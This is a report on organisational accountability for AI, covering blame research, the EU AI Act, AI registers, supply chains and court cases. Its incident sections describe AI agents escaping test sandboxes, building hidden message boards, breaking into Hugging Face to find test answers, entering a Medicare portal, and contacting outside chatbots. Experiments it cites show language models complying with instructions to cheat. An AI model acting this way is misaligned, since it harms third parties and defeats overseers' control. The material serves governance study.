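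The conviction came almost 17 years after the crash. The press had blamed the pilots long before, so who takes the blame can depend on who is judging and how long they have to investigate.

Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses after technicians entered commands quickly in a particular order. Investigators traced this to a software error, and the manufacturer was blamed. Elish suggests the technicians avoided blame partly because the accidents became public only after months of inquiry, and because they had no way of knowing the machine had malfunctioned. She chose her cases to explain the idea, so they don't show how often operators become crumple zones.

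### How observers divide blame

Experiments can separate the operator's mistake from the machine's. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad, Sydney Levine and colleagues asked people about imaginary accidents in which a car controlled by two drivers killed a pedestrian. Either driver could be a person or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a person or a machine. When a person and a machine both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than the person.

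This supports part of Elish's account. A human error can draw attention away from a technical one, though people don't automatically blame the human. She describes a fatal accident in Arizona in 2018 that fits this pattern. A self-driving Uber car failed to recognise a pedestrian, and its automatic braking had been switched off, but the safety driver had also looked down. The local police chief soon said that Uber was probably not at fault and that he might seek charges against the driver.

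Blame can also shift between people. In *Shifting the Blame* (2012), the economists Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher let participants divide money themselves or delegate the choice to someone else. Recipients could then punish the participant or the delegate. When the delegate chose an unfair split, recipients mainly punished the delegate, so delegating protected the person who delegated.

Neither experiment tested an employee who approves a machine's proposals. But a case reviewer who approves a bad increase has also made a mistake, and her name is on the file. Her managers' decision to give her three minutes per case is much less visible.

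### Asking a machine to cheat

If delegating a decision reduces the blame for it, people may delegate things they would be ashamed to do themselves. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested this in 13 experiments. In the basic task, participants reported ten private die rolls and were paid from one cent for a reported one to six cents for a reported six, so they could earn more by lying.

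In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a machine do it. The researchers varied how they instructed the machine:

| Who reported, and how | What the participant did | Approximate share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reported each roll | 95% |
| A machine following rules | Specified what to report for each of the six results | 75% |
| A machine trained on examples | Chose one of three sets of example reports, from honest to always six | 50% |
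| A machine given a goal | Set a dial between "maximise accuracy" and "maximise profit" | 15% |

People were more likely to ask for cheating when they could describe it less precisely. Köbis and colleagues attribute this to reduced moral discomfort, since a person who turns a dial towards profit never has to tell the machine to lie. In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and the results were very similar among the half who did. The interfaces measured honesty differently, but the main findings held when the researchers compared the numbers reported.

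In a later study, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for both human agents and language models. They did not ask the models to cheat significantly more often than they asked people, but the models were more likely to comply. When an instruction called for full cheating, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 79%. Across this task and another about evading tax, human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of such instructions, even though refusing cost them money.

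Telling a model explicitly that it must not misreport die rolls reduced compliance the most, especially when the researchers added this to the end of the user's instructions. A general reminder about honesty worked less well. All four models are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often. The stakes were only a few cents, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often managers would cheat at work.

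The experiments still suggest that organisations could lose a check without noticing, which is that employees may refuse or report dishonest instructions. If a product manager told four hundred underwriters to mislead customers, some would probably refuse and one might report it to compliance, but an AI agent might do it. The manager may not even have to ask, because a goal such as "increase balances" leaves the method to the agent. This is another reason to review the goals and instructions that teams give their agents, as well as the outputs. However, Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to machines may leave more evidence than delegating to people, which would help a governing body that looks at the records.

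### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act secures

The EU's AI Act includes human oversight among its requirements for high-risk systems, a category that covers assessing people's creditworthiness. The European Commission's *Article 14* text requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people assigned to do so must be able to:

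- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each decision. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Some uses in law enforcement and migration are exempt from this requirement.

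The company that uses a system, the deployer, has its own duty. Under the European Commission's *Article 26* text, it must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. Together, the two articles cover some of a reviewer's needs much better than others:

| Need | What the Act requires | How well this secures it |
|---|---|---|
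| Information | An understanding of the system's limits and its output | Largely, though not figures on how it treats different groups |
| Time | Nothing specific; "necessary support" might include it | Weakly |
| Competence | Competence and training | Yes, though the Act sets no measure of either |
| Power to refuse | The ability to override or stop the system, and the authority to do so | Yes |
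| No penalty for refusing | Nothing specific | No |

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, criticise how the Act deals with automation bias. The Act requires providers to enable reviewers to be aware of the bias, but it occurs at the deployer, which decides how the reviewers work. Awareness may not help much either, given Green's evidence that the bias survives training. The duty would also be difficult to enforce, because proving that a reviewer relied too much on a system often requires knowing what the right decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards being written for the Act should refer to current research on the bias and hold both providers and deployers accountable.

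The case reviewer could therefore have everything the Act clearly requires and still have only three minutes per case and a manager who counts the cases she closes. The lender could fix both problems without new technology by limiting her daily caseload and removing closed cases from her targets. But it would have to hire more reviewers or grant fewer large increases, and the product team, which has a growth target, would have good reason to object.

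## What the central office cannot see

The lender's executive committee can cap a reviewer's caseload only for AI systems it knows about. It learns about them mainly from the register, but some systems are never registered, and a registered system can still do things that nobody at the centre hears about.

### Why systems go unregistered

Somebody has to add each system to the register, and a purchase, project approval or security review usually prompts them to do it. AI can now enter a company without any of these.

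The central office can miss shadow AI, meaning AI tools that people use at work without its knowledge or approval. A case reviewer with three minutes per case has an obvious reason to paste a customer's file into a free chatbot and ask for a summary. The lender has no purchase record for the chatbot, and the reviewer probably doesn't think of a website as a system she should report.

Suppliers also add AI features to software that a company already uses. The lender may have approved its customer service software years ago as an ordinary database. If an update lets it draft replies to complaints, the register is out of date even though nobody at the lender did anything.

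Employees can also build agents themselves. An analyst might set one up in an afternoon to email customers who are late with a payment, and it could still be running after she leaves the company.

Finally, agents can start other agents. OpenAI trains its models to launch small numbers of subagents when they have a tool for doing so. A subagent may exist for only a few minutes, so a register that staff update every quarter can't list each one. It could list the parent agent and what it is allowed to start, but the number of agents covered by that entry might then grow from three to three hundred in a day.

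Polls are a poor guide to how many systems a register leaves out. Executives can't count tools they don't know about, employees may not admit to breaking a rule, and some of the companies that publish these polls sell software for finding unapproved tools. IBM's survey, for example, recorded executives' impression that the IT department can't keep up, not the number of missing systems.

Interviews give a better idea of the causes. In *Trust and Transparency in AI*, McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK whose employers used AI in their core business. Ten described departments that worked in isolation, and ten said they had to take on "blind faith" that outside suppliers complied with the rules. Thirteen described a rush to introduce AI without properly considering the risks.

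Only three of the 15 participants mentioned AI councils or steering committees, and all three said their companies needed clearer lines of responsibility. The participants came from the researchers' own professional networks, so these numbers can't show how common the problems are. But the three accounts suggest that setting up a committee doesn't settle who is responsible for what.

### Estimating what is missing

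A company can estimate how much its register misses by comparing it with a second list compiled in a different way. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then catch another batch and count how many have marks.

Suppose that the lender's register lists 120 systems. A separate scan of network traffic and software licences finds 150, and 60 of these are also on the register. The scan therefore found half of the registered systems. If it also found half of the unregistered ones, then 150 is half of the total:

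total = register × scan / overlap = 120 × 150 / 60 = 300

The register lists 120 of about 300 systems, or 40%. The scan found another 90, which the lender can now investigate. About 90 more appear in neither the register nor the scan.

This assumes that the two lists are independent, meaning that a registered system is no more and no less likely than an unregistered one to show up in the scan. That is often untrue, because a large official system is easy to find by any method, while a small tool that one person uses is hard to find by any method. Here is a company where the same scan and the same register would give the wrong answer:

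| | Large systems | Small tools | Everything together |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 100 | 300 | 400 |
| On the register | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Found by the scan | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| On both lists | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Estimated number | 100 | 300 | 300 |

The combined estimate is 100 too low, and the register actually holds only 30% of the systems. The separate estimates for large and small systems are both correct because the lists are independent within each group. A company should therefore estimate the two groups separately if the lists overlap enough.

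The estimate can also be too high. This happens if the scan mainly finds chatbots that people use in a browser and the register mainly lists software that the company bought, because few systems will then appear on both lists. It also happens if staff don't notice that two entries with different names are the same system. If they missed 10 of the lender's 60 matches, the estimate would rise from 300 to 360.

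Chance also adds some uncertainty. With the lender's numbers, the usual formula gives a 95% range of roughly 260 to 340. This range excludes the true figure of 400 in the table because the formula accounts for chance but not for lists that depend on each other.

The estimate leaves out tools that neither method could find, such as a chatbot on someone's own phone, so most companies should probably treat their result as a minimum. It also counts a meeting summariser and a credit-scoring agent as one system each. A register that holds 40% of systems might therefore cover nearly all the important decisions or very few.

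### Tracing an action through a chain of agents

When something goes wrong, the lender also has to find out which agent did it, who or what instructed that agent, and which organisation was running it.

For example, the lender's agent might ask a data supplier's agent for a customer's income. The supplier's agent might then start a helper, which asks a third company's agent and gets back the income of another person with the same name. The lender's log would show a request and a plausible answer. The supplier's log might show that the helper ran, but not why it chose that company. Only the third company would have a record of the mix-up, and it wouldn't know that the answer had lowered anyone's credit limit.

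To trace the error, someone would have to get all three logs and match their entries. If investigators could trace each step 90% of the time, and the failures were independent, they could trace a five-step chain only 59% of the time.

Shared credentials make it harder to trace an action to a particular agent. If twenty agents use the same login, the log alone doesn't show which of them deleted a file. OpenAI gave many of its test agents the same login to an internal service for downloading software packages, and the agents used it to leave messages for one another.

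How much an organisation can do about this depends on who else is involved. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes three situations. In the first, one organisation governs every agent and can act on the whole system. In the second, several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, so each depends on the others to follow them. In the third, agents operate on public infrastructure with no central authority, such as the open internet. Giving each agent its own identity and linking the logs would help in the first situation, but on the open internet, whoever runs the other agents may not cooperate or even be known.

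Outsiders sometimes have to work from circumstantial evidence. In September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that AI agents had written roughly 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

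The researchers correctly guessed which company was behind the posts without seeing any of its logs. Fortune (2026) reported that about half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, and that the posts stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI came to the site. Neither clue proves much alone, since anyone can choose a username. OpenAI then acknowledged that its agents had written to outside websites and that it had not disclosed this.

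### How OpenAI discovered its part in the Hugging Face attack

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into it during OpenAI's test of how well its models could exploit software weaknesses. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it ran the agents in environments that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. The agents got out and looked for the answers to the test.

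OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published on 26 August, includes a detailed history of who noticed what:

| Date | What people knew | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission | Agents continued to use the message board in June |
| 27 June | OpenAI's responders linked an alert to the test and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop |
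| 5–6 July | Responders found that agents had taken control of the shared software service | They rebuilt the service, and testing resumed on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Nobody at OpenAI had noticed the attack | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face knew that AI agents had attacked it, but not whose | It disclosed the attack publicly |
| 17 July | OpenAI knew only what Hugging Face had disclosed | It asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its own data |
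| 19 July | An alert showed OpenAI that agents were misbehaving on its own systems | It investigated, with no sign yet of a link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored elsewhere | The two companies compared evidence and found the link |

OpenAI told the public the next day.

OpenAI had set up the test and chosen the models, so this was not shadow AI. A perfect register would have listed the test and the models, but it wouldn't have shown what the agents were doing. The people who did know something about that didn't get the information to those who needed it.

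The responders on duty on 27 June knew about the message board. According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents were still unaware on 5 and 6 July of the board and of how significant the agents' communication was. They therefore approved or allowed repairs to the service without understanding how the agents had been using it. By 8 July, agents were back on the internet and had built a new message board.

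Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. It also says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be true, but it is easier to design a monitor for an incident one has already studied.

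Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack in hours instead of days. The records were detailed enough to reconstruct what the attacker had done, but the company didn't know which model was behind the attack.

On 20 July, OpenAI and Hugging Face found that they each had part of the evidence. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found. It had also found the address of an OpenAI system, and an account that OpenAI's agents had been using on an outside service.

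OpenAI was also lucky. The alert on 19 July came from agents that were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company says those agents played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. Without that alert, OpenAI might have taken much longer to investigate. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The later report indicates that the team needed both the unrelated alert and Hugging Face's evidence to make the connection when it did.

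Even after that, OpenAI had trouble finding everything it needed to switch off. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work with the family of research models was shut down, but on 29 July they found another version from the same family and shut that down too. If a leading AI company can overlook a running model during an emergency, a quarterly register at an ordinary company is unlikely to be complete.

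The independent evidence covers a shorter period. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three people from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July.

The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and that about 700 took part in the attack. But according to Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026), they cautioned that the logs had missed some activity and that they had needed AI agents to help read the rest. The warnings in May and June fall outside the period they examined, so the account of who knew about those warnings comes mostly from OpenAI itself.

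### Three months between a breach and the prime minister

OpenAI discovered the second incident while checking for others like the first. During an internal evaluation in June 2026, it had asked an agent to research spending on medicine. The agent got into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the country's public health insurance, Medicare. It opened non-public files, though OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

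The Australian government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach in parliament on 23 November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses them to reconstruct the response. In Australian time, the breach took place on 19 June, and the prime minister's office learned of it 92 days later:

| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
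| From that record to OpenAI's email to Services Australia | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

For the first 54 days, apparently nobody at either organisation knew about the breach. OpenAI found it only by searching the records of billions of agent runs. At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI hadn't reported it, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Services Australia was responsible for the portal but depended on OpenAI, whose agent had broken in, to report the breach.

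The next 29 days are harder to excuse, because OpenAI had the information. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* quotes the company's explanation that it was "validating and investigating the facts". A company that reports every suspicion will send out false alarms, but OpenAI could have said what it suspected and corrected itself later. Kwon told the hearing that it should have done so. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that he opened with an apology.

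OpenAI finally emailed an inbox where the public can report security problems. Services Australia's security staff saw the email almost 36 hours later, during a daily check. After a weekend, they confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, rated the impact as low and took the portal offline. The minister's advisers heard about it on 17 September, and the minister's office told the prime minister's office two days later.

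Nine days was fairly quick for a problem the agency considered minor. The low rating was reasonable on technical grounds, since the portal mostly held aggregate statistics. But a foreign company's AI agent had broken into a government system, which a prime minister would want to know about even if the files were mundane.

On 19 September, somebody in the minister's office asked whether the agency had involved Australia's AI Safety Institute. The agency's head of information security said it hadn't, because staff had concentrated on cybersecurity. The person who had asked suggested contacting the institute on the Monday, "as we will get asked when they were advised". This late suggestion illustrates Bovens's argument that people behave differently when they expect questions.

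OpenAI made a similar mistake. In KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon says that staff "were thinking about this as a technical situation" and so wrote to technical contacts. OpenAI also says in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the Hugging Face attack mainly as a security issue.

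In each case, how the first people involved classified the event affected who else found out. A security team will naturally tell other security teams and fix the vulnerability. It may not occur to them that they should also tell the people who decide how the company trains its models, or a government minister.

The governing body could ask for a rule that staff report certain events upwards, such as an agent getting past a restriction, whatever their technical severity. Under such a rule, OpenAI's leaders would have received the observations of May and June, although at a company with billions of agent runs they might also receive far more reports than they could read.

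### Searching the records afterwards

OpenAI could find the Medicare breach two months later because it had kept the records. This supports the view that AI can make an organisation easier to oversee. If a human researcher had guessed their way into the portal in June, OpenAI would probably have had no records to search.

But the search is expensive. In the week before the Sydney hearing, OpenAI said it was reviewing about 50 petabytes of data, at a cost of more than US$500,000 a day. The review goes back to November 2025. By the hearing, the company had notified more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. The lender has far fewer records to search, but it would still need to know what to look for. Its logs recorded every credit limit that fell after the change of instructions, but nobody had searched them by type of employment.

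Anthropic's head of safeguards told the hearing that the company had also searched, reviewing hundreds of millions of transcripts, and had found no similar breaches of Australian government websites. Both companies were checking their own agents, and an outsider can't easily tell whether a company found nothing because there were no breaches or because its search was incomplete.

OpenAI may also have disclosed more incidents to investigators than to the public. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the state says that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times, but had publicly reported only 27 incidents when the state filed its complaint. No court has tested these claims, and the figure of 80 doesn't mean 80 successful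 attacks. If the claims are true, anyone relying on the public reports would have known about roughly a third of the cases.

OpenAI says it now monitors training runs as they happen. Kwon told the hearing that this had allowed the company to notify the government of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours. It had taken the company 83 days to tell Services Australia.

But California's complaint also alleges that on 20 September an agent escaped its test environment and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's systems flagged the incident within minutes. According to the complaint, nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for another two hours before a human reviewer intervened.

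## How responsibility passes between AI providers, suppliers and deployers

OpenAI could search for breaches because it ran the models, the agents and the test environments itself. The lender rents its language model and buys its credit files, so other companies hold many of the records it would need for a similar search. If one of those companies' systems causes a wrong decision, the customer will still complain to the lender. Whether the lender can find the cause and fix it depends on its contracts, technical access and the law.

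### Chains of AI services

Few companies can afford to train an advanced AI model, so most rent one. The provider runs the model on its own computers, and the customer's software sends it data and gets back an answer. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) describes what happens when several companies connect their systems this way to produce a result jointly. For example, a university may buy exam-monitoring software from a firm that has repackaged Amazon's facial recognition.

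When Nissenbaum wrote about the problem of many hands in 1996, a software company typically combined other people's components into one product and shipped it. In a chain of services, each company keeps control of its own part while the others use it. The model provider can therefore change how the lender's agent behaves without altering anything the lender owns.

The chain can also differ from one decision to the next. If a video service detects a face, it might send the image to a second company to identify the person, and the result might go to a third company that raises an alarm. If there is no face, the second and third companies are not involved. Sometimes nobody can list all the companies in a chain until it has produced its result.

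Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a company can't see its own supply chain. (Tibebu and Shemtaga's theorem uses the same term in an unrelated sense.) A company generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those companies deal with, but little beyond that. Its knowledge of the companies it deals with directly is also incomplete. The model provider doesn't know what each customer uses the model for, and the customers don't know how the provider trained and tested it.

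A full risk assessment needs both kinds of knowledge, so Cobbe and colleagues conclude that the horizon makes effective risk management "difficult if not impossible". This is too strong for a case like the lender's. The lender could have spotted the cuts for self-employed customers in its own figures, without knowing anything about the model's training. But it needs to know the cause to stop the harm from recurring, and the cause may lie beyond the horizon.

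Companies in a chain also depend on one another unequally. A large provider would lose little if one customer left, but that customer's product might stop working without the provider. Providers can therefore offer non-negotiable standard contracts. In these, they reserve the right to change or withdraw the service, and they disclaim responsibility for what happens when people use it. Nissenbaum saw similar terms in the 1990s, but a software company then lost much of its practical control once the customer had the disk.

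One large company can appear at several points in the same chain. It might host the model provider's systems, sell an AI service to the data supplier and host the lender's software. Cobbe and colleagues see these chains consolidating around Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A fault at one of these companies could affect hundreds of lenders at once, but a single repair could help all of them. According to a review of the paper on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss new work, such companies are tempting targets for regulators but also have the resources to influence the rules.

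### Why developers look only at their own part

The people who build AI components may not feel responsible for what happens further along the supply chain. Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI engineers for *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* and found that they often saw ethical questions as beyond their power, abilities or job.

In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Widder and Nafus explain that modularity splits up the knowledge people need to feel responsible. Modularity is the practice of building software from parts that a programmer can use without knowing how they work inside. The maker of a component can't see who will use it or for what, and the user can't see whether its training data was biased.

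Interviews with 27 people can't show how common this attitude is. It is often reasonable. An engineer who writes a tool for reading bank statements can fairly say that discrimination in lending isn't her responsibility, and nobody could build large systems if every programmer had to understand every part. The attitude becomes a problem when a fault doesn't lie in any one part.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why the company using a system may not know about a risk that others created. A supplier may know about the risk but keep it confidential, the supplier may not know about it either, or the risk may arise only when components from different suppliers interact. Forcing suppliers to disclose what they know would help only in the first case. In the third, somebody has to test the assembled system, and in the lender's case, only the lender has all the components.

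### Tracing a wrong income figure

The lender's agent once asked a data supplier's agent for a customer's income and got the income of another person with the same name. Suppose the customer earns 48,000 a year, but the supplier's agent returned 21,000, and the lender's agent halved her credit limit. She complains, and an employee tries to find out what happened.

The employee starts with the lender's own log, which contains the request, the answer and the agent's reasons. He compares the income figure with the customer's payslip and restores her limit the same day. But if he stops there, the agent may request her income again next month, get the same wrong answer and cut her limit again.

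He then has to check whether the language model misread the supplier's answer. The answer and the agent's reasons both give 21,000, so the model probably used the figure it received. If the figures had differed, he could have repeated the request, but the provider might have changed the model in the meantime, and he can't look inside it.

Next he asks the data supplier, whose log shows only that a helper agent got the figure from a third company. The supplier could prevent similar errors by matching people by date of birth as well as name. The lender can ask for this change but can't make it. If the supplier refuses, the lender can only rely on its contract or switch suppliers.

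The lender has no contract with the third company and may never learn its name. That company holds an accurate record about somebody else, so it has no reason to think anything is wrong.

The table shows what the lender might be able to do at each stage if it operates in the EU and has fairly typical contracts. The last column includes duties under the AI Act that don't apply yet.

| Where the employee looks | What the contract allows | What he can see or change | What the law adds |
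|---|---|---|---|
| The lender | No contract needed | The whole log; he can correct the income and the limit | The lender must correct inaccurate personal data |
| Model provider | Standard support, on terms the provider can change | The model's answers, but not its workings | General documentation, but no duty to explain one answer |
| Data supplier | Disputing a record, and perhaps an audit | Only the answer it sent | A written agreement on information and technical access |
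| Third company | Nothing | Nothing | Little that the lender can use directly |

The customer has legal rights, but they may not help her find the source. Cobbe and colleagues note that the EU's highest court has confirmed people's right to know who received their personal data. But a company that doesn't know the recipients can name only their categories. If she asks the third company for her data, it may truthfully reply that it has none, because the record that harmed her belongs to someone else.

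*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes the result of such gaps as a "nobody's fault" environment and attributes it partly to poor record-keeping and a lack of common standards along the chain.

The lender could have prevented this error without tracing its source, by having its agent compare each new income figure with the previous one and refer any fall of more than a third to a person. No supplier would have to agree to this check, and it would work whichever company had made the mistake. It wouldn't catch an income figure that had been wrong from the start, so the lender would still need some evidence of where its data came from.

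### Who bears the loss under the contract

AI makes it easy to move work between companies, but responsibility doesn't necessarily move with it. In *Redrawing the AI Map*, Hydari and Muzaffar (2026) distinguish where people start and route a task from where somebody reviews the result, signs it off and defends it later. They argue that responsibility is most likely to stay with the customer if the work is hard to check or if a supplier can't take over responsibility for it. A supplier could reasonably guarantee a postcode lookup, which is easy to check, but a creditworthiness decision is much harder to verify, and the lender's regulator will still expect the lender to explain it.

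The paper is a theory with illustrations, so it doesn't measure how often companies divide work in this way. It does identify a problem the lender has already had: when a company writes its decision rules as instructions to an AI agent, those rules may have no owner, version history or tests. The company is still responsible for the decisions the rules produce, even if another firm's agent carries them out.

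A contract can shift some of the cost of an error even if it can't shift accountability. Suppose a fault in the rented model costs the lender 2 million in compensation and repairs, and the contract limits the provider's liability to one year's fees of 300,000. The lender bears at least 1.7 million, even if the provider was entirely at fault. If the lender's insurance excludes losses caused by AI, the lender can't recover that amount from its insurer either.

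Such a cap also reduces the provider's incentive to take care. If the same fault hit 50 similar customers, they would lose 100 million in total, but the provider would owe them at most 15 million. A repair costing 20 million would benefit the customers far more than it cost, but the provider would lose money on it unless it expected the unrepaired fault to drive customers away or lead to a fine. As in Holmström's model, the party that could prevent the loss bears too little of it.

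There are good reasons for standard terms, however. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin suggests that critics may overlook how hard it would be to negotiate many separate contracts in supply chains that keep changing. A provider that charges 300,000 a year also can't cover losses on every customer's loan book without raising its prices. A liability cap makes sense where the customer is better placed to limit the damage, as with the wrong income figure, but less sense for a hidden fault in a model that only the provider can examine.

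A contract doesn't always determine a company's legal role. In EU data protection law, a "controller" decides why and how to use personal data and has the main duties, while a "processor" follows the controller's instructions. According to Cobbe and colleagues, AI providers usually claim in their contracts to be processors, even where they use customers' data to improve their own services. The EU's highest court looks at the facts rather than the label in the contract. But that label is tested only if somebody sues or a regulator investigates.

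### What the AI Act asks of each company

The EU's AI Act divides duties among providers of general-purpose models, providers of AI systems, and deployers. One company can have more than one role. The lender calls itself a deployer, but it built its agent around a rented model and put the agent into service under its own name, so it is probably also the provider of a high-risk system. It would then have to meet the requirements for design, testing and documentation as well as those for use.

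Article 26 requires the lender, as deployer, to assign human oversight, follow the system's instructions for use and monitor how it works. If the lender has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend the system's use. It must also keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months.

These duties are weaker where the lender depends on others. It has to make sure the input data is relevant and representative, but only as far as it controls the data. It has to keep its own logs, but not the data supplier's, which are the ones that would have shown the mix-up.

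Under Article 25, a customer that uses a general AI system for a high-risk purpose, such as credit decisions, becomes the provider of that system, and the original provider ceases to be one. In 2023, Cobbe and colleagues criticised the draft Act for making companies responsible for training and testing they could not influence. They feared that such companies would simply claim to comply.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments, specifies what the original provider must give the new one: enough technical documentation to assess compliance, information about known limitations and ways the system fails, and targeted access for testing. These duties don't apply if the original provider has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

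*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes draft European Commission guidelines that would make it harder for a provider to escape all these duties by adding a one-sentence disclaimer to its terms. A general-purpose system would count as high-risk unless the provider consistently excluded high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and other materials. A disclaimer wouldn't be enough if those materials indicated that high-risk uses were feasible and foreseeable.

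If a provider consistently excludes credit decisions, a lender that ignores the exclusion could take on all of a provider's duties with no right to the original provider's help. Lenders therefore have a good reason to read the terms before they build anything. Some providers may also have a reason to accept the duties, since banks that want AI for credit decisions would otherwise have to buy from someone else.

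A different rule applies when the lender builds its own system from other companies' parts. The provider of a high-risk system and each supplier of a model, tool or service for it must specify in a written agreement the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The rule exempts suppliers that make tools and components, other than general-purpose models, publicly available under a free and open-source licence.

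Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that the most difficult gap may involve suppliers of tools for AI agents. An agent may use one company's tool to read bank statements and another's to send payments, and these tools largely determine what harm it can do. Their makers usually provide neither a general-purpose model nor an AI system, so the Act mostly leaves their duties to the written agreement. The Commission's AI Office may publish voluntary model terms, but a large supplier could still refuse to change its standard contract for a small lender. The lender would then have to stop using the tool or be in breach for lacking the help it needed.

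Gardhouse and colleagues don't think all duties should move upstream to the model provider. A provider can't anticipate every risk that arises once a customer connects the model to particular tools and data. But some problems, such as a tendency to reproduce sensitive training data, are easier to fix once in the model than in every product built on it.

None of this helps the lender yet, because the European Union has postponed the duties for high-risk systems until technical standards and national authorities are ready. For systems classed as high-risk because of their use, including credit assessment, the start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI that forms part of regulated products such as machinery, the new date is 2 August 2028. The lender can ask for the same information before then, but its suppliers will provide it only if other laws require it or the lender has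 enough bargaining power.

### What courts have decided

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia ruled on a deployer's attempt to avoid responsibility for its own software. Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot wrongly told him he could claim the reduction after travelling, and Air Canada refused to pay.

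Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected it. It found that Air Canada was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from an ordinary page or a chatbot, and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt about C$650 in damages.

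The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. The case also involved only the passenger and the airline, so it didn't settle whether Air Canada could recover the money from a supplier. But the ruling is consistent with what the lawyer Jessica Eaves Mathews expects, which is that courts will look first to the company that deployed the system.

*Mobley v. Workday* concerns whether the supplier can also be liable. Derek Mobley and other job applicants sued Workday, although it hadn't considered hiring any of them itself. They alleged that its software, which many employers use to screen candidates, discriminated by race, age and disability.

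In July 2024 Rita Lin, a federal judge in the Northern District of California, rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, according to AI Law Wiki's *Mobley v Workday Inc*. But she allowed the applicants to argue that Workday was the employers' agent, meaning that it acted on their behalf. The law firm Akin's *Court allows discrimination claims against AI hiring tool to proceed* explains that employers had plausibly delegated their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates to Workday. She relied heavily on how much the software decided by itself.

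The case has since grown:

- In May 2025 the judge gave preliminary approval for applicants to pursue the age claim as a group. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that Workday can challenge this after both sides have exchanged evidence.
- In 2026 she rejected Workday's argument that the federal age discrimination law doesn't let job applicants sue over disparate impact, according to HR Dive. Disparate impact means that a practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage, even if nobody intended it to.
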